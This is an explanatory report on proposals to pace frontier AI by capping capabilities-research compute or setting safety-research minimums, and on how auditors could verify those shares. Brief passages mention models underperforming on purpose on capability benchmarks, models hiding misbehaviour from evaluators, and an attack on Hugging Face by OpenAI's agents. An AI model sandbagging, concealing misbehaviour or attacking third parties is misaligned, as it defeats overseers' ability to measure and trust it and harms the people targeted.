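The full minimums are for a later stage. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all want an early trial and suggest a safety minimum of 5–20% for it.

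### A ceiling of 20%

In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean, proposed limiting capabilities research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then move compute from capabilities research to other uses. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, by their colleague Lifland (2026), argues that disclosure has to come first because nearly any limit on AI research can be violated using unmonitored chips.

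Larsen and Dean's website for the plan gives an example company whose capabilities allocation falls from 66% to 20% of all compute, while customers' share rises to 51%. The columns below don't quite add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that screens for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
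| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% is the 64% for capabilities research plus 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Larsen and Dean count that 2% as capabilities because otherwise a company could improve its models through its customers.

Safety research belongs in the fourth row. If it fills that row, its share of research compute rises from 5.9%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure for July, to 37%. The example company would then pass the one-third target of 2023 without anyone setting a target for safety. But the row may include other work, since the definition of capabilities research that Westover and Sheffield wrote for this kind of limit also excludes some narrow product development.

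The ceiling frees 46% of the company's compute. Customers get 32 of those percentage points, and safety research and misuse screening get 7 each. Every permitted use grows to about 2.7 times its old size, so the company's existing priorities determine how the freed compute is divided. A lab that started with half as much safety research would presumably end up with half as much too.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter ceiling of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

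### Why relabelling is harder under a ceiling

Under both kinds of limit, a company gains by describing capabilities research as something else. A floor makes this easy, because somebody has to decide what safety research is, and a company that falls short will want every borderline project to count. Relabelling alone raised the invented lab's safety share of research compute from 9% to 25%.

Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also makes models safer, so training from human feedback counts toward the limit. A company over the limit can comply by serving more customers, without anyone having to decide what counts as safety research. An auditor can more easily confirm that a customer exists than judge the purpose of an experiment.

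Westover and Sheffield point out that a ceiling also has a simple fallback, because a regulator could classify everything an AI company does as capabilities. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work, but would drop those exemptions if they proved too hard to judge. A safety floor has no such fallback, because a regulator can't measure safety's share without deciding what counts as safety.

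Part of this advantage comes from the strict definition rather than the ceiling. A floor could use an equally strict definition, as Anthropic did when it left projects that serve both safety and capabilities out of its 6%. Under a ceiling, the strict definition also has a drawback, which Westover and Sheffield accept. A safety project that happens to improve models must compete for the same scarce compute as work that only improves them.

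A lab could disguise research as serving customers by selling an outside firm access to its model, having the firm generate training data with it, and buying the data back. To prevent this, the August plan would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

A ceiling also doesn't guarantee any safety research. The example company could use all of its freed compute to serve customers and leave safety at 4%. People who want both a slowdown and more safety research need a floor as well, which is why the August plan has one.

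### A quarter of compute at 205 points

On 19 November, a day after Larsen and Dean's post, a LessWrong user called ptd suggested a milder commitment that would take effect later. AI companies would promise to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and more as models improve further. The index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. No company or government seems to have taken up the proposal.

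The 25% comes from the earlier comparison with nuclear plants, and the 205 from a comparison of damage. ptd estimates that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, cost $700 billion, and that the most damaging AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost roughly $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

To get from one to the other, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Starting from $4.5 billion, the middle of the range for the hack, damage would have to grow 156-fold to match Chernobyl. That takes 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, which gives 205 on the index.

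ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it completely. If danger doubled every 3 points, the threshold would be 191, and if it doubled every 10 points, it would be 242. The length of a task is also a poor measure of the harm a model could do. The damage from an attack depends on who attempts it and how well the target is defended, so a single theft is a weak starting point for a curve.

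The two numbers are also unrelated, so even if both comparisons were sound, they wouldn't show that a quarter of compute is enough to control models at 205 points, or that less would be too little.

The timing is a more serious problem, because safety research takes time to produce results. On ptd's assumptions, the commitment takes full effect when an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant pays for the containment building before switching on the reactor. ptd also cites a forecast from the AI Futures Project's model that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything at about 210 points, only one doubling after the commitment takes full effect.

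ptd concedes that 25% at so late a stage "seems like a bad joke" beside plans that hold capabilities research below 20%. The defence is political. Companies might actually agree to it, and a modest commitment with a clear trigger would set a precedent for stricter ones. This is a fair point, and the trigger is the most useful part of the idea. A company gives up little by agreeing today, and if models improve more slowly than expected, the obligation comes later. A lower threshold would keep these advantages and leave more time for the research. It would still need a score that companies can't manipulate, and the AI Futures Project warns that they might make their models underperform on purpose. It suggests using some private benchmarks and testing unreleased models as well.

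The table below compares the proposals by applying each one to Larsen and Dean's example company. Figures are percentages of the company's total compute, except in the last column. This assumes that "25% compute" means a quarter of all compute, which ptd doesn't specify, and that customers keep their current share unless the proposal changes it.

| | Customers | Safety research | Capabilities research | Safety's share of research compute |
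|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 19% | 4% | 64% | 6% |
| A third of research compute for safety | 19% | 23% | 45% | 33% |
| ptd's 25% | 19% | 25% | 43% | 37% |
| Larsen and Dean's ceiling | 51% | 11% | 19% | 37% |
| AI Futures Project's two floors | 70% | 25% | 5% | 83% |

ptd's target and the November ceiling both give safety 37% of research compute, but the first leaves capabilities research with more than twice as much compute as the second. If the pace of research follows the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the company would work at 82% of its old pace under ptd's target and at 54% under the ceiling. A safety share of research compute therefore says little about how far a plan would slow a lab down.

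### Would rivals abroad catch up?

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who responded to Amodei's first essay by arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart. Amodei partly agreed with the objection, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as the lead of US companies allows. If the delay were longer than that lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

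The case for any ceiling depends on the size of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts it at about 4–8 months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies learn a good deal by training on the outputs of American models and using methods American labs discovered, so they would have less to copy if those labs slowed down. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close, and that better security might lengthen the lead, since American labs can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models.

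These replies support a short slowdown better than a long one. Larsen and Dean's 15% ceiling would cause a delay of about a year, using up the whole lead on the group's more favourable estimate and exceeding it on the other. A safety floor uses up much less of the lead. In Gan's model, a one-third target delayed the lab by less than two months.

Amodei's answer in November was to keep controls on exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. If the controls hold China back, American labs can slow down for longer.

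### What it would cost customers and investors

A ceiling on capabilities research benefits current customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before, whereas a safety floor with no ceiling lets a company meet the floor by taking compute from its customers. The drawback of a ceiling is that better models take longer to arrive, a delay that Gan's model also includes.

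Investors may lose more than customers. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling up AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions, which puts them under pressure to keep offering better models. They also have to keep customers from moving to models that anyone can download and run, often more cheaply.

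The AI Futures Project answers that companies earn money by serving customers, and that a large minimum share of compute for customers lets them keep doing so. That is true as long as demand keeps up. A company that suddenly had 2.7 times as much compute to sell, but no new model to attract buyers, would probably have to lower its prices. It would be even worse off if it were the only company to accept the ceiling, because its customers could leave for a competitor with a better model. A rule for all frontier labs would remove the danger from domestic competitors, but not from foreign ones.

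### What if algorithms matter more than chips?

The newest objection comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reported on 4 December that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same chips, has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

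This finding is a problem for limits on the size of a training run, since a lab with better methods can build a stronger model within the same limit. It is less of a problem for the AI Futures Project's plans, which limit all capabilities research. Labs find better methods by running experiments, and Larsen and Dean count those experiments towards the ceiling. Kaplan also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab that loses 70% of its compute for capabilities research should therefore find new methods more slowly.

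The ceiling would still weaken over time because it is a share of a growing total. If the example company's compute triples every year, 19% of it will equal the old 64% after about 13 months. If better methods also made each chip three times as productive every year, the company would get as much from its capabilities compute as it did before the ceiling in less than seven months. The second figure is too pessimistic because methods would improve more slowly with fewer experiments, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

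Some methods also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small runs only 1.1 times as efficient but large ones 4 times as efficient. A lab with little compute would gain less from such discoveries, which strengthens the case for a ceiling. Davidson examined a slightly different question, whether AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone, and concluded that the need for scale would probably slow this down only a little.

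As a partial remedy, the AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure what frontier models can do, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares in response. If better methods kept capabilities rising too fast, the shares for customers and safety would go up. The group also sees a drawback in any constant share, which gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is worth less. Adjusting the shares would help with that too, as would reserving the strictest limits for the most dangerous stage.

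OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that labs agree to limit the models themselves, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lab could cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Better methods would bring a lab to a limit sooner, so it couldn't use them to get around the limit. In his reply, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would push labs to do more of their work in that second stage.

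## Could anyone check that a company met its target?

No outsider can currently confirm what share of its research a frontier lab devotes to safety. The dispute over OpenAI's 2023 pledge stayed unresolved because the company never settled how to calculate its 20%, published no account of how it used its compute, and gave no independent auditor access to its records. Anthropic's 6% is clearer because the company said what the figure was a percentage of and what it left out, but no outsider checked it before publication either.

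Ordinary company accounts don't show how much research went to safety. Anthropic's stock market filing disclosed its total compute bill, but American accounting rules require only a total for research and development, not a breakdown by purpose. A financial auditor has no reason to ask which experiments were about safety.

Lawmakers face a similar problem with rules that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in how cost and compute are counted create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to make gaming harder, to work the same way across companies and countries, and to avoid discouraging responsible risk management. For example, a compute threshold that also counted safety tests would give companies a reason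 to test less.

### Logging and sorting the work

The most detailed procedure so far is in Larsen and Dean's November 2026 plan for a ceiling on capabilities research. A company could use the same procedure to measure the share of its research that goes to safety.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It also links the job to the AI agent that launched it and to any jobs or agents it started, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its beginning. For customer use, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company trains on that text. It includes transcripts unless the company has agreed not to keep them.

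The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI uses, and later publishes its conversion ratios. These ratios can change the safety share substantially. Suppose a lab gives its safety teams 1,000 older chips and its capabilities teams 4,000 newer ones. Safety has 20% of the chips, but only 9% of the compute if each newer chip counts as 2.5 older ones, and 6% if each counts as 4.

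Next, AI systems and people use Larsen and Dean's strict definition to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines, broken machines and new racks not yet in use.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the result every two weeks or so. A series of reports would show whether safety's share falls while a big model is in training, which Anthropic's data from a single week in July could not show. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, with large projects more likely to be chosen.

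A sample of that size can catch a large error in one report, but catching a small one may take several. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category really went to capabilities research, the 30 random draws in one report would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the fraction were 2%, one report would include such a project only 45% of the time, but a year of reports, with 780 descriptions, would almost certainly include several. Someone would still have to recognise those projects from a short description.

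Finally, a third party verifies the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the company uses its visible compute as it says and that it has no hidden compute. For OpenAI and Anthropic, an auditor could compare the log with bills from the cloud companies that own nearly all the chips these labs use. Google DeepMind would be harder to check this way, because its parent company owns the chips.

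### What an auditor could read from the sample

The table below shows Larsen and Dean's example company again, before any cut to its capabilities research. The right-hand column lists the evidence an auditor would get from their log.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | Code, datasets, owners and linked jobs |
| Other research | 4% | Code, datasets, owners and linked jobs |
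| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Links to the activity they screened |
| Serving customers | 19% | Accounts, models and amounts of text |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | Accounts, models, amounts of text and a note that the company trains on it |
| Idle | 7% | The company's estimate |

If all the other research counts as safety, safety's share of research compute is the 5.9% worked out earlier (4 out of 68). If the auditor accepts the classifiers as safety research too, the share rises to 11% (8 out of 72). If customer use that feeds training counts as capabilities research and the classifiers don't count, the share is 5.7% (4 out of 70).

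All three results are far below a third and also below a fifth, so the auditor could report that the company had missed either target without deciding how to treat classifiers. The definition would start to matter if the company came close to a target.

An auditor couldn't check every target with a compute log alone. The 2023 call was for a third of the research budget, so the auditor would also need payroll records and data costs, sorted by purpose. A log that starts now also couldn't show whether OpenAI met its pledge, unless the company kept comparable records from July 2023.

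### How accurate could the check be?

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to keep up with rivals would have strong reasons to exploit the method's weaknesses. They think additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, "even under significant adversarial pressure". That figure is their own estimate, and no lab appears to have tried the system.

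An error of that size would matter much more for a safety minimum than for a ceiling on capabilities. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a reported 20% for capabilities under the proposed ceiling might really be 26%. That is still far below the 66% the company started from, so the audit could confirm a large slowdown. But it couldn't confirm that the company in the table does any safety research, because safety is only 4% of its compute.

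If that company adopted a one-third target, it would report using about 23% of its compute for safety and 45% for capabilities. If 6 percentage points of the safety compute were actually capabilities work, its true safety share would be a quarter of research compute. To check a minimum properly, an auditor would have to examine the safety category much more closely than the rest, which is feasible because the category is small.

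The standard of proof also depends on who is checking whom. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China, where a cheater might gain a strategic advantage. It predicts that checking only broad totals, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would not be enough. A regulator checking a domestic company has an easier job if it can demand records and question staff.

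### Safety work that makes better products

A company with a safety target can end up classifying ordinary work as safety work without anyone lying, which is partly why Larsen and Dean list misclassification among their biggest concerns. OpenAI's pledge similarly came to cover more kinds of work between 2023 and 2024.

Training from human feedback, an alignment technique, is probably the best-documented case of spillover, in which safety research also improves capabilities. In a 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 follow people's instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, over 100 times as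 many. OpenAI then used the same approach to build ChatGPT.

Scalable oversight is harder to classify. It means helping people judge work that they couldn't check on their own, for example by having a second AI system point out flaws. Better feedback makes a model less likely to learn the wrong goal, but also better at difficult tasks that customers will pay for.

Capabilities research that also makes models safer may be among the most useful safety work a lab does, so never counting it as safety could push researchers towards less valuable projects. But if it always counts, a company can meet its target with work it would have done anyway. Suppose 10 of the 64 units of capabilities research in the sample disclosure are of this kind. Safety's share of research compute is then 5.9% if none of the 10 units count, 13% if half do and 21% if all do.

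An auditor could publish both ends of that range rather than a single figure. A company would then do best to base its promise on the strict end, where relabelling helps least, and list the mixed work separately. The auditor could also require the company to recalculate earlier years whenever it changes a definition, as accountants do after a change in accounting policy, so that a jump caused by new labels wouldn't be mistaken for new research.

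Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, even if they disagree about how much a given project helps capabilities. An easy test would be to have two panels independently sort the same hundred project descriptions. If they disagreed about 30 of them, the definition would be too vague to enforce. Westover and Sheffield would also ignore activities that use little compute. That saves the auditor a lot of work and makes sense for a ceiling, but it is a drawback for measuring safety, because a theorist who needs hardly any chips barely counts toward the share.

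A lab could make large sacrifices for safety while the share of its research that goes to safety stayed low, because some costly measures would not count toward that share. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Dario Amodei's reply to a critic, which lists things Anthropic did for safety at a commercial cost. They include strong safeguards against biological misuse and, in Mowshowitz's summary, the delay of a model called Mythos. Anthropic's 6% excludes the compute that runs safety classifiers, and a delay reduces sales without using compute.

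### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Judging projects by their results would avoid much of the argument over labels, but only if the tests measured something other than general ability. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by combining each language model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then measuring how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

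Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. For instance, more capable models tended to do better on a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. But more capable models also know more about dangerous subjects, so by that measure safety got worse as capabilities improved.

A benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. But a company can raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a stronger model. Suppose a gain of 10 points in capability usually brings 6 points on some safety benchmark, and a new model gains 10 points in capability and 7 on the benchmark. Only 1 of those 7 points is evidence that safety research achieved anything extra. An auditor who credited the company with all 7 would in effect be rewarding it for capabilities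 research.

Tests also become less reliable when models can detect what evaluators are looking for. Chan and colleagues warn that a model's attempts to hide misbehaviour could make it hard to know whether safety is improving. For now, auditors can use test results to question a doubtful project, but not as a substitute for counting the compute.

### What outsiders can see now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires AI companies to disclose some of their safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, partly in documents called frontier AI frameworks, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. The law also covers reports of serious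 incidents and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

None of these duties appears to cover the share of research that goes to safety. A company could describe its risk assessments in full without revealing whether safety gets 1% or 30% of its research compute. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first add their compute disclosures to the SB 53 framework, then move them as soon as possible to a channel where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports.

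California's legislature has also passed SB 813, which would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Certification could help with the shortage of trusted auditors, but not with their costs. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. An auditor who used AI to sort a lab's research jobs might face a similar bill, and would be more independent if someone other than the lab paid it.

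Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with the embedded evaluators it had promised. Anthropic plans for them to monitor key metrics such as those it published in September, which include how it allocates compute, so they might check the 6% or a later figure. This arrangement comes closer than any other now in place to covering a safety share, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum for the evaluators to enforce.

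METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what outside reviewers can see and publish. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed training compute, staffing data, staff surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

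Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material.

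METR used that freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These terms might work better for a safety share than for METR's own question. A percentage reveals no research methods, and Anthropic has already published one, so an evaluator could confirm or dispute it in a sentence. The reasons for classifying particular projects would be much harder to publish, because they would describe unreleased research. Readers would therefore have to trust the evaluator's judgement on the borderline cases that decide whether a company meets a strict target.

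Companies could instead report confidentially to governments. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for this. They call the distribution of compute a promising statistic to collect, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would allow a much narrower estimate of safety's worldwide share, but they wouldn't show whether any one company had kept a promise.

The newest commitments come from the six companies that signed the White House accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January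 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. The published list of agreed tasks doesn't mention compute allocation, research budgets or a safety share, so an auditor could complete them all without learning how much safety research a company does. A company that wanted to prove its share could add a check of it to the auditor's contract, but none of the six appears to have said it will.
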